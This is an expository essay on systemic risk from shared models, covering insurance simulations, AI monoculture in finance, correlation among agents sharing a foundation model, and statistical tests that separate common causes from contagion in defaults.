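A shared risk model can harm insurers even without a fire sale. In *A simulation of the insurance industry*, Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) simulated a market for catastrophe insurance to study what happens when firms rely on few risk models. They were concerned about Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, which require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200 and to use only certified risk models. Certification probably improves quality, but it has encouraged insurers to buy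 models from a few specialist vendors. In a survey by the Bermuda Monetary Authority, the share of firms using only one vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017.

The simulation has 20,000 insurable properties, or similar risks, in four regions. Insurers and reinsurers, which insure the insurers, accept new business only if their capital covers twice the value at risk from their risk model. Each risk model underestimates the danger in one region and overestimates it in the other three. Heinrich and colleagues compared an industry in which every firm uses the same model with industries in which firms use two, three or four models in equal shares. They ran each version 400 times, with the same catastrophes at the same times in all four versions.

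The published version of *A simulation of the insurance industry* counts the events in which more than 10% of firms went bankrupt:

| Risk models in use | With reinsurance | Without reinsurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,212 | 4,385 |
| 2 | 3,013 | 2,453 |
| 3 | 1,981 | 1,686 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 1,229 |

The total number of bankruptcy events, large and small, hardly changed with the number of models, but the number of firms that failed together did. With one model, the worst events bankrupted more than a third of the industry. An industry with four models had about 21% more insurers and left about half as many properties uninsured.

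A simpler case with four insurers shows how this can happen. Suppose each catastrophe strikes one of four equally likely regions and ruins any insurer whose model underestimates the danger there. If the insurers use four models that each underestimate a different region, every catastrophe ruins one insurer. If they all use the same one of these models, one catastrophe in four, on average, ruins all of them and the rest ruin none. The average is one failure per catastrophe in both cases, but insurers that share a model fail together because a common shock hits firms with the same weakness.

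Reinsurance adds a direct tie, because an insurer can lose money when its reinsurer fails. In an industry with four models, reinsurance raised the number of large events by 332, while replacing the four models with one raised it by 2,651. Sharing a model therefore did much more damage than direct ties in this simulation, though 332 is a net figure, because reinsurance also absorbs losses. With only one model, this benefit outweighed the harm, and reinsurance slightly reduced the number of large events.

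Heinrich and colleagues describe their simulation as entirely hypothetical and not fitted to data from an actual insurance market. The insurer MS Amlin funded the work. The researchers made all the risk models equally accurate to isolate the effect of diversity, so one good model for everybody might still be better than several bad ones.

Suppose the four insurers share a better model that fails only for a type of catastrophe that makes up 5% of the total. The average number of insurer failures per catastrophe then drops from one to 0.2, but whenever one insurer fails, all four do. The shared model is preferable unless losing four insurers at once does more than 20 times as much harm as losing one. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that diversity may be worth having even if one vendor's models are superior, which is plausible when the difference in quality is small. *Decorrelating the Advice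 Layer* (2026) cites a supporting result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a common algorithm can lower overall welfare even when it is more accurate for each user.

### Why AI might make risk models more alike

Gensler and Bailey (2020), in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, extended the concern about uniformity to deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. They expected deep learning to bring better predictions, greater efficiency and wider access to finance, but warned that uniform models could increase herding through a common cause rather than imitation.

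Gensler later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission. When his warning attracted attention again in 2023, Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) described two further pressures. People who trained together tend to think alike, so their models may be alike too. Regulation could also backfire if limits on what AI systems may do led them all to act the same way, or if firms decided it was safest to use a few large providers with spotless reputations.

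Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that AI should be good at finding the best ways to measure and then manage risk, and that firms adopting these methods come to hold the same beliefs about risk and act on them in the same way. They add that the cost of computing power, data and skilled staff favours a few large vendors, so most firms may have to rent their analysis instead of building it. The market for financial data is already concentrated, and many firms outsource risk management to systems such as BlackRock's Aladdin.

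A supervisor that rents the same system as the firms it oversees may also share their blind spots. If the system gives a bank harmful advice, the supervisor's copy might not flag it. Even systems from different vendors could share a weakness, because they have few crises to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43.

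*SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, an opinion piece in Institutional Investor, disputes that AI would make matters worse. It argues that traditional quantitative funds already form a monoculture because they rely on the same few decades-old methods, whereas deep neural networks are idiosyncratic and adaptive. If so, AI could make the methods in use more varied. However, *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) distinguishes between similar forecasts and similar ways of representing the market, and examines whether agents that seem to disagree in normal times might converge under stress.

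*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed the crowd less often than financial professionals had. Such agents could still make the same trade without imitating one another, because they started with the same beliefs.

### A model of runs by AI investors

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) formally model part of the argument in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*. Investors choose whether to stay in a market or run, for example by selling assets or withdrawing funding. A crisis occurs if the share who run reaches θ, the resilience of the system. Staying costs c and brings in b if there is no crisis, while running pays zero. Each investor sees only a noisy private signal of θ and doesn't know what the others will do.

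An investor on the borderline between running and staying thinks any share of investors, from none to all, is equally likely to run. The chance that the share is below θ is then θ, so staying is worth bθ − c on average. Running is worth zero, so the two choices are equally good when θ = c/b. If c is 3 and b is 10, a system with a resilience below 0.3 suffers a crisis and a stronger one survives.

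Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI makes private signals more accurate. This leaves the threshold at c/b, so crises become no more likely, but behaviour becomes more extreme. Fewer investors run by mistake above the threshold, and nearly everybody runs below it.

Investors may also see a public signal. If it is accurate enough relative to their private signals, the model can have more than one equilibrium, which allows self-fulfilling panics. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI systems will give more weight to shared information because they have similar data, designs and objectives. But because the result depends on relative accuracy, self-fulfilling panics become less likely if AI also sharpens private signals, as they assume elsewhere in the model. AI could therefore make these panics more or less likely, and the model does not establish which effect is stronger.

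Speed has a clearer effect. Suppose AI investors always get out when they run, but humans succeed only with probability p. If AI investors make up a share μ of the market, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

When c/b is 0.3 and p is 0.5, the threshold is 0.15 in a market with only human investors and 0.225 if half the investors are AI systems. Markets with a resilience between those figures would survive with only human investors but suffer a crisis when half are AI systems. This result requires AI systems to be alike only in speed, so a greater diversity of models would not remove the danger.

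Halting trade might not be enough either. Danielsson (2025) argues in *AI and financial stability*, a December presentation, that institutions can't simply switch off AI systems they depend on, and that trying to might cause more disruption.

The case that AI will make crises worse thus combines formal results with claims that nobody has derived from a model:

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
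| More accurate private signals make runs more complete, but not more likely | Derived |
| An accurate public signal allows self-fulfilling panics | Derived, from an earlier result by Hellwig |
| Faster exit raises the crisis threshold | Derived |
| AI systems give more weight to shared information | Assumed |
| Better risk measurement makes firms' beliefs and actions more alike | Argued in words |
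| High costs leave many firms dependent on a few vendors | Argued in words, with some evidence of concentration |
| Supervision pushes firms towards the same AI models | Conjectured, with a precedent in insurance |

Later theoretical work may not fill these gaps. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, every agent runs the same procedure on shared data and risk models, and its orders move prices that feed back into the risk check, much as they do for the ten funds. The model therefore assumes uniformity rather than deriving it. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes an index of AI monoculture that supervisors could track, but presents its recommendations as conditional on the model's assumptions and calibration.

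## Models of agents that share a decision-maker

Agents built on the same foundation model may agree on some decisions and differ on others, but most models that link AI to financial crises assume that AI systems act alike. It is useful to measure similarity instead, usually as the correlation ρ between two agents' actions, which is 1 if the actions always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.

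### What an extra agent adds

Suppose N agents each place an order. The size of each order varies from day to day with variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' orders is ρ. To find the variance of the average order, add up the covariances of all N² pairs of agents and divide by N². N of these pairs match an agent with itself and contribute σ² each. The other N(N − 1) pairs match two different agents and contribute ρσ² each. The result is

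variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

As the number of agents N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero but ρσ² stays the same, so adding agents cannot reduce the variance below ρσ².

The average of n independent agents has a variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the expression above gives the effective number of agents:

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies a formula from survey sampling to teams of language models. With 100 agents and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the effective number of agents is about 3.3. Adding agents cannot raise this number above 1/ρ.

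| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The floor matters in a market because orders add up. If 100 independent agents each buy or sell one share with equal probability, most orders cancel out and the net order has a standard deviation of 10 shares. If each pair of orders has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 55 shares, so the market has to absorb much larger net orders even though each agent still trades only one share.

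When some pairs of agents are more alike than others, the formula still holds with the average correlation. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between agents on the same model and 0.1 between agents on different models. The effective number of 100 agents is then 1.7 if they all use one model, 4.4 if they divide equally among four, and 9.2 if each uses its own. Using more models raises the effective number, but whatever the models have in common limits the increase.

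Agents' results can be highly correlated even if the agents do not influence one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that when copies of one model answer questions independently, their results are correlated because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each copy is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones. The correlation between two copies' results is then 0.64.

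The effective number also leaves out errors that never vary. If every agent always overvalues a company by 10%, averaging their estimates does not reduce that error, even if their other errors are independent. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests on rough numerical estimates, about 87% of the squared error came from biases that copies of a model shared on particular questions.

### The same correlation with different worst cases

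Pairwise correlation determines how much the share of agents that fail varies, but not the chance that most agents fail at once. Suppose 100 agents each fail at a task 5% of the time, and the correlation ρ between any two agents' failures is 0.3. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses, for tractability, a model in which all agents share a single outcome with probability ρ and are independent otherwise. In this model, all 100 agents fail together 1.5% of the time (0.3 × 5%).

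The same failure rate and correlation can arise because some tasks are hard. Suppose about 15% of tasks are hard, each agent independently fails 33.5% of those, and no agent fails the rest.

| | Agents share one outcome 30% of the time | About 15% of tasks are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 12 | 12 |
| Chance that at least 25 fail | 1.5% | 14.5% |
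| Chance that more than 50 fail | 1.5% | 0.003% |

Hard tasks are the greater danger if 25 failures are enough to overwhelm the system, but a shared outcome is far worse if it takes more than 50. A supervisor who knew only the failure rate and the correlation could not tell which of these systems was in use.

The pattern also determines whether backup copies are worth having. Suppose a firm runs several copies of a model and needs only one right answer, which it can reliably recognise. With shared outcomes, the chance that every copy fails never drops below 1.5%. With hard tasks as in the table, there is no such floor, and ten copies all fail only about three times in a million. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use this kind of floor to compare parallel copies with a single agent that has the same total budget and thinks for longer. In their model, enough copies outperform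 the single agent if the floor is below the error rate that the agent would still have with unlimited thinking time.

Separately trained models can also share failures if they learn from the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study the chance that several models all misjudge the same person. Training again on the same data may produce a model that judges that person correctly if the error came from a random choice made during training, but it will not help if the data contain nothing about similar people.

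Suppose one qualified borrower in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group. A random sample of 1,000 borrowers has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every lender that trains a model on such a sample may reject the group's members. With a sample of 5,000, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, lenders need more data to make this kind of joint failure rarer, however they train their models.

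### Agents and models as a network

Caccioli and colleagues' network links each bank to the assets it holds. If agents replace the banks and foundation models replace the assets, each link shows which model an agent runs on. A model with many users then resembles a widely held asset, because a fault in it can harm all its users at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) gives examples of such faults: a change that makes the model invent facts in response to certain prompts, a security hole in the software that runs it, or a regulator's order to withdraw it.

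The comparison holds only for the initial failures. A failing bank hurts others that hold the same assets when it sells them, but a failing agent doesn't normally make its model worse. A flaw in the model therefore causes many of the agents that use it to fail at once, and if they share nothing else, the failures don't spread further.

Failures can lead to further failures if the agents' actions affect a common price, queue or resource. Faulty trading agents might sell a stock until its falling price triggers sales by agents that use a sound model. Customer-service agents that keep repeating a failed request might slow a payment system for everyone. If one AI provider goes down, its customers might all switch to another and overload it. To represent these cases, the network needs a third group of nodes for the markets and services that agents use.

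Diversification also works differently for models than for assets, because a bank's losses on several assets add up, whereas the effect of using several models depends on how an agent combines them. Suppose each of five models independently has a 1% chance of a serious fault. An agent that needs all five to work, because each handles one step of a task, has a 4.9% chance of failing. An agent that follows a majority vote of the five has about a 0.001% chance of failing. But if every agent follows the same vote, they all fail together when it goes wrong.

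### When a shared flaw outweighs links

A calculation with invented numbers can compare the damage from a shared model with the damage from direct ties. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.001 chance of failing by themselves, so on average one does. Each failure causes an average of 0.5 more through messages or other links. The expected total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. In general, it is 1/(1 − r), where r is the average number of further failures that each failure causes.

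Suppose also that 300 of the agents run on a model with a hidden flaw that has a 0.01 chance of being triggered. The flaw adds 3 expected failures. The links add only 1, because one of the 2 failures would have happened without them. The links add as much as the flaw when r is 0.75. When r is 0.9, they add 9 of the 10 failures expected without the flaw.

| Source of failures | Expected failures | Chance that at least 300 agents fail |
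|---|---|---|
| Separate failures, r = 0.5 | 2 | practically zero |
| Separate failures, r = 0.9 | 10 | about 0.2% |
| Shared flaw, without links | 3 | 1% |

At r = 0.9, links do more damage on average, but the shared flaw is about five times as likely to bring down 300 agents. The 0.2% figure assumes that the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution and ignores that a population of 1,000 eventually runs out of agents. Accounting for the limited population would reduce both the 10 and the 0.2%.

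In practice, the agents with the flaw would have links too. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use a standard formula for a problem that starts in many places at once. If a fraction g of agents is affected at first, the final fraction G satisfies

G = 1 − (1 − g)e^(−rG)

If the flaw first causes 300 of 1,000 agents to fail, about 440 would eventually fail when r is 0.5 and about 590 when r is 0.9. The flaw's contribution to expected failures therefore rises from 3 to 4.4 or 5.9. Links increase the losses from a shared flaw, so treating the two as rival explanations of a large loss can be misleading.

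If r is above 1, links can also be the main source of tail risk. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical links, such as shared passwords, from messages in which a compromised agent persuades another to act. If each failure causes 0.8 more through technical links and 0.4 more through persuasion, neither kind of link can sustain an outbreak alone. Together they bring r to 1.2, and in a very large population, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 31% of agents. With one separate failure expected among the 1,000 agents, the chance of such an outbreak is roughly 27%, compared with 1% for the shared flaw.

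Adding the 0.8 and the 0.4 assumes that an agent persuaded to take an action can also spread the problem through technical links. If it can pass on only the message, no large outbreak occurs unless one of the two numbers exceeds 1 on its own. An auditor who checked only technical links could still miss an outbreak spread by persuasion.

Nagaraj and Lee also model agents that partly imitate their peers. If each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, imitation multiplies the average harm by 1/(1 − λ). When λ is constant, imitation amplifies a shared risk but cannot create one, because independent errors still average out in a large group.

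The result changes if agents imitate one another more under stress. Suppose each agent's own harm averages 1, and λ rises from 0.2 in calm periods to 0.8 in a crisis. Average harm rises from 1.25 to 5, however many agents there are and even if each runs on a different model. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that no experiment has tested this conjectured increase in imitation.

### The capital needed for 256 agents

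A firm or insurer may be able to afford a large average loss that arrives in small, regular amounts, but it also needs to know how much it would lose in a bad year. Nagaraj and Lee measure this with expected shortfall, the average loss over a given worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. Suppose a shared shock has a 0.5% chance of costing every agent 100, and each agent's other losses are independent and average 1. The expected loss per agent is 1.5. In a very large group, the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes is 51 per agent, and adding more agents doesn't reduce it, because the shock occurs in half of those outcomes and hits every agent.

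Nagaraj and Lee also simulated agents that handle customer accounts. One agent operating alone needed $2,245 of capital to cover its recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. In a group of 256 independent agents, this fell to $153 per agent, not far above the expected loss of $59. When all 256 ran on one base model, each needed $782, about five times as much as in the independent group. This is still 65% less than a single agent needs, although Nagaraj and Lee write that agents on one model gain essentially nothing from diversification.

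All the parameters are illustrative. Each session gives the agent 12 opportunities to do harm, and 3% of sessions are attacked. An attack raises the chance of a harmful financial action at each opportunity from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the recoverable share of the damage from 85% to 25%, and makes the damage spread 2.5 times as far. A common factor, with an assumed correlation of 0.55, influences which sessions are attacked. The gap between $153 and $782 therefore shows what strong dependence would cost, but it is not evidence that agents sharing a model are that dependent.

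Insurers face the same difficulty. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) estimates the expected cost of a model-wide failure as its probability times the number of agents times the average loss, much as the earlier example multiplied 0.01 by 300 to get 3 failures. An insurer can pool individual agents' ordinary mistakes, but adding more customers of the same AI provider doesn't diversify the risk of a bad model update. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who similarly said that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one client but cannot easily price many losses from a single provider's failure.

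### A more accurate algorithm can produce worse results

A shared algorithm can be harmful even if it never breaks down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The evaluators make independent errors, while the algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

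Suppose there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. This factor is 0.5 for the human evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, so a human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire before the firm knows who will choose first.

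| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and get 123.6. If both had kept their evaluators, they would have got 124.1. The firm that hires second bears the loss. When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the second name on the list because the other firm has already hired the first. An independent evaluator would give it a new opinion on the remaining candidates.

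Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two general conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that two competing firms would both adopt even though doing so leaves them jointly worse off. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is better on average than the second name on the same list. Second, a firm choosing second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking.

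The theorem refutes the claim that a more accurate algorithm must improve collective decisions, but it does not show how often one makes them worse. In the three-candidate example, the problem arises only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between 59.3% and 60.5% of the time, and the loss is less than 1%. Below that range, adopting the algorithm is no longer always a firm's best choice. Above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

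### Doubts about the case against monoculture

Raghavan later co-wrote *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which disputes several common objections to algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or closely related algorithms. One objection is that someone rejected by a shared algorithm will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list. If the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people left without one is the same whether or not firms share an algorithm.

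With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out, whether employers share an algorithm or use different ones. A social group's chance of exclusion is also the same under both systems if nothing is known about the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude that group when there are too few jobs to reach the bottom of the list, while a mixture of algorithms might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but several different ones still can through an unlucky combination of choices. Discrimination may also be easier to detect when all decisions come from one ranking.

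This reply is weaker where the number of places is not fixed. A lender may approve every applicant who scores above a threshold, and an applicant is then more likely to get at least one approval if lenders use different algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan accept this point for hiring by threshold, but object that it depends on there being more jobs when employers use a mixture of algorithms. This is doubtful for jobs, but an increase in loans is more plausible, since a bank with enough funding can lend to everyone who qualifies.

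Another objection is that a shared algorithm gives people too little control over their prospects or makes the system too easy to game. Hedden and Raghavan see arguments for and against this objection. They give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm wastes information. Several different algorithms can pool more evidence and are more likely to try unfamiliar kinds of candidate.

Even so, firms could combine the different algorithms into one ensemble and all use it. Hedden and Raghavan show that such an ensemble can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better, though they are unsure whether it is feasible. An ensemble would probably make fewer mistakes than the algorithms in it, but agents that all relied on it would still make its mistakes together, like the insurers that shared a better risk model.

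## Statistical tests that separate shared causes from spread

Each of these models calculates losses from a known cause, but a researcher with real data has to infer the cause from the losses, even though very different causes can produce the same pattern.

In an invented history of two firms, neither fails in 85% of years, only the first fails in 5%, only the second fails in 5%, and both fail in 5%. Each firm therefore fails in 10% of years, and if the failures were independent, both would fail in only 1% of years. A hidden common cause could explain the excess if one year in five is bad and, in a bad year, each firm has a 50% chance of failing, whatever happens to the other. Contagion could explain it just as well if each firm has a 7.8% chance of failing by itself and a firm that does so has a 31% chance of bringing down the other.

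Both explanations produce the same four percentages, so a longer history of the same kind would not help to choose between them. Economists call this an identification problem. But if a government rescue kept the first firm from ever failing, the second firm's chance of failing would stay at 10% under the common cause and drop to 7.8% under contagion.

### The reflection problem

A well-known version of this problem is explaining why people in the same group behave alike. They may imitate one another, respond to one another's characteristics, or behave alike without responding to one another because they have similar characteristics or face the same conditions. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called this the reflection problem, because someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell from the movement alone which causes which.

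Suppose a researcher finds that each fund in a group sells an amount equal to its own loss plus the group's average loss. If the average loss is 2, a fund that has lost 3 sells 5, and the average sale is 4. The funds may be imitating one another, each adding half of the average sale to what it would have sold anyway. Or they may ignore one another's sales and treat the average loss as a sign that their assets are worse than they thought.

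The algebra shows why a regression cannot settle the matter. Let a fund's sale be

y = ηz + γz̄ + βȳ

where z is its own loss, z̄ is the group's average loss and ȳ is the group's average sale. Averaging both sides over the group gives ȳ = (η + γ)z̄/(1 − β), so the average sale is always a fixed multiple of the average loss. Substituting this back gives

y = ηz + [(γ + βη)/(1 − β)]z̄

The data show that η and the expression in square brackets both equal 1. Pure imitation (β = 0.5, γ = 0) and no imitation (β = 0, γ = 1) are both consistent with this. But if a regulator persuaded one fund not to sell, the others would sell less only if they were imitating it.

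Manski found that inference is impossible unless the researcher already knows who belongs to which group. Even then, much depends on how the traits that define the groups relate to the traits that directly affect behaviour. If the two are unrelated, every group has the same average loss, so there are no differences between groups to analyse. If one completely determines the other, every fund in a group has the same loss, and the researcher can't separate a fund's own loss from the group's. Inference is more feasible when the two are moderately related.

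Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the problem arises only in models where people respond to a single reference group. A fund might respond to several, such as its local rivals and distant funds with the same strategy, but the researcher would still have to know which groups each fund watches.

### Similar parties form ties

Data on who is connected to whom cannot on their own separate shared causes from spread, because people and firms choose their connections and tend to form ties with similar others, a tendency called homophily. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. Both then gain weight because of their injuries. A researcher who knows about the friendship but not the injuries might conclude that weight gain spreads between friends. Similarly, two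 banks that specialise in shipping might lend to each other because they know the business, and then both fail when shipping slumps.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that researchers usually cannot use observational network data to separate homophily, contagion and the effect of people's own traits on their behaviour, unless they make strong assumptions about the form of the process or have measured the relevant traits.

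One proposed test compares the two directions of a one-way tie. If Pat names Lee as a friend but Lee does not name Pat, influence should run mainly from Lee to Pat, so a stronger association in that direction might seem to show influence. Shalizi and Thomas show with simple examples that this asymmetry does not identify a causal effect.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute similarity to a common local cause when it came from imitation. Suppose funds in two cities choose at random between two equally good assets, then copy other funds, mostly in their own city. The funds in each city may settle on a different asset, so that location predicts what a fund holds. Shalizi and Thomas found that very simple models of imitation can produce substantial correlations of this kind.

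Measuring every trait that affects both ties and outcomes would remove the confusion, but *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* describes this as generally impossible without close control over data collection and a lot of money. Even if every such trait were measured, connected people might still have similar outcomes because they share an environment.

### Correlations that rise with volatility

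A common test for contagion between financial markets is whether their correlation rises in a crisis, but the correlation can rise merely because prices have become more volatile. Suppose market Y moves one for one with market X, plus independent movements with a variance of 9. In calm times, X has a variance of 4, so it accounts for 4/13 of Y's variance, and the correlation is the square root of 4/13, or 0.55. In a crisis, X's variance rises to 16. X then accounts for 16/25 of Y's variance and the correlation is 0.8, although Y responds to X exactly as before.

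Forbes and Rigobon correct for this with the formula

corrected correlation = r/√(1 + d(1 − r²))

where r is the correlation in the crisis and d is the proportional rise in the variance of the market where the crisis began. Here r is 0.8 and d is 3, so the corrected value is 0.8/√2.08, or 0.55, the same as in calm times. The three crises in which they found almost no contagion after this correction were the US stock market crash of 1987, the Mexican devaluation of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997.

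Forbes and Rigobon define contagion as a significant increase in how closely markets move together after a shock to one country. Their correction therefore helps to show whether a link became stronger, but not what the link consists of. If investors who lose money in X always sell some of Y, losses pass from X to Y in both calm times and crises, and the corrected correlation stays the same, so Forbes and Rigobon would call this interdependence.

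The correction holds only if X affects Y but not the reverse, no third factor moves both markets, and the variance of Y's own movements stays constant. In a later review, *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, Rigobon warns that when volatility changes, two-way effects and omitted factors produce biases that vary over time.

Suppose markets X and Y do not affect each other but both respond to a common factor, whose variance rises from 4 to 16 in a crisis. Each market also has its own independent movements, with a constant variance of 9. The correlation between the markets rises from 0.31 to 0.64. X's total variance rises from 13 to 25, so d, the proportional increase in that variance, is 0.92 and the corrected correlation is 0.51. Because this is still above 0.31, a researcher would wrongly conclude that a direct link between the markets had strengthened.

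The correction can also hide a real change. In the original example, suppose the variance of Y's own movements quadruples along with X's, and Y starts to move by 1.5 for every 1 that X moves. The crisis correlation is then 0.71 and the corrected value is 0.45, which is lower than in calm times even though the link has become 50% stronger.

### Do observed factors explain corporate defaults?

Corporate defaults offer a different kind of evidence because each one has a date. They cluster in recessions, when many firms are weak at once, so researchers have tested whether any clustering remains after accounting for the state of each firm and the economy.

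In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) studied 2,770 US non-financial firms from January 1979 to October 2004, during which 495 defaulted. They estimated each firm's default risk every month from four observed factors: its stock return over the past year, the return on the S&P 500 index, the interest rate on three-month government debt, and its distance to default, which measures how far its assets exceed its debts relative to the assets' volatility.

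They then replaced the calendar with a clock that advances by one unit each time the expected number of defaults across all firms adds up to one. The clock runs fast in a recession and slowly in a boom. If the observed factors account for all the dependence between firms, defaults arrive independently and at a constant average rate on this clock. The number of defaults in each interval of equal length then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

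| Length of interval, in expected defaults | Number of intervals | Variance if defaults are independent | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 116 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 77 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 58 | 8.0 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 46 | 10.0 | 20.1 |

The actual variance was higher than expected for every interval length, and twice as high for the longest. Das and colleagues concluded that the observed factors, as they had modelled them, could not explain all the clustering, even after they added growth in industrial production. But the unexplained part was small. They could reproduce it by adding a correlation of 1% to 4% between the hidden variables that trigger defaults in a standard credit model. An earlier study that did not remove the effect of observed factors had estimated this correlation at 14% across industries and 20% within them. The comparison is rough, but it suggests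 that observed factors account for most of the correlation.

The test cannot show whether the remainder comes from contagion, an unobserved common factor or an error in the estimated risks. Kramer and Löffler (2010), in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, argue for error. In similar data, more than half of the 414 defaults fell around the 1st or the 15th of the month, probably because many bonds pay interest on those days and firms default by missing a payment. When Kramer and Löffler allowed for this pattern and estimated each month's risks using only the previous five years of data, most of the tests no longer found excess clustering.

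This weakens the conclusion of Das and colleagues but does not show that defaults are independent. Re-estimating the model on recent data may build the effect of a slow-moving common factor into its estimates, because a run of unexplained defaults would raise the estimated risk of every firm.

The test can also miss contagion. In a thesis essay written with David Lando, Nielsen shows that it mainly tests whether the estimated risks are right. If one firm's default lowers another's share price, the second firm's measured risk rises and the clock speeds up, so the extra default no longer looks surprising. Indirect contagion could be missed in the same way, because fire sales work through prices and two of the four factors depend on the firm's own share price. A study of this kind could therefore count losses from a fire sale as the effect of observed factors.

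### Adding a hidden factor, then contagion

In *Frailty Correlated Default*, Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) added an unobserved factor, which statisticians call frailty, that raises or lowers the default risk of all firms together. It might reflect, for example, poor accounting at many firms that investors discover only after a few of them collapse. The data were almost the same, with 2,793 firms and 496 defaults. Duffie and colleagues inferred how the factor changed over time from periods when defaults were more or less frequent than the observed factors predicted. They estimated that it made defaults about three times as likely in 2001 as in 1995.

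To show how much this matters, they calculated how many of the 1,813 firms active in January 1998 might default over the next five years. They compared three versions of the model, keeping each firm's own default risk the same across all three.

| What firms share besides the observed factors | 95th percentile of defaults | 99th percentile of defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144 | 150 |
| The starting level of the hidden factor | 180 | 204 |
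| The hidden factor throughout | 216 | 265 |

In all, 195 firms defaulted. That outcome was practically impossible if firms shared nothing beyond the observed factors, but it fell at about the 91st percentile if they shared the hidden factor throughout. The hidden factor mattered only for how many firms would default together and did not help predict which ones would. Similarly, sharing a risk model among insurers changed the size of their joint failures much more than the number of events.

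After the study, the main question was how large the hidden common risk was, rather than whether observed factors were enough. Total defaults in 1990 and in 2001 each exceeded the 99.9th percentile of the forecast made without a hidden factor, and bunching on the 1st and 15th of the month cannot explain such high yearly totals. But Duffie and colleagues left out direct contagion, such as the effect of the car-parts maker Delphi's 2005 bankruptcy on General Motors, because their framework could not handle it. Since they inferred the hidden factor from unexplained defaults, their estimate of it may include some effects of contagion.

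Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, estimated all three sources together. Their model includes observed and hidden factors and also lets a firm's default risk depend on when other firms defaulted. They rejected the hypothesis that observed and hidden factors were enough to explain the clustering, and found strong evidence of contagion. Once the model included contagion, the remaining unexplained clustering was insignificant. *Financial Mathematics ’08* (2009) describes an early version of the model that used US defaults from 1970 to 2006.

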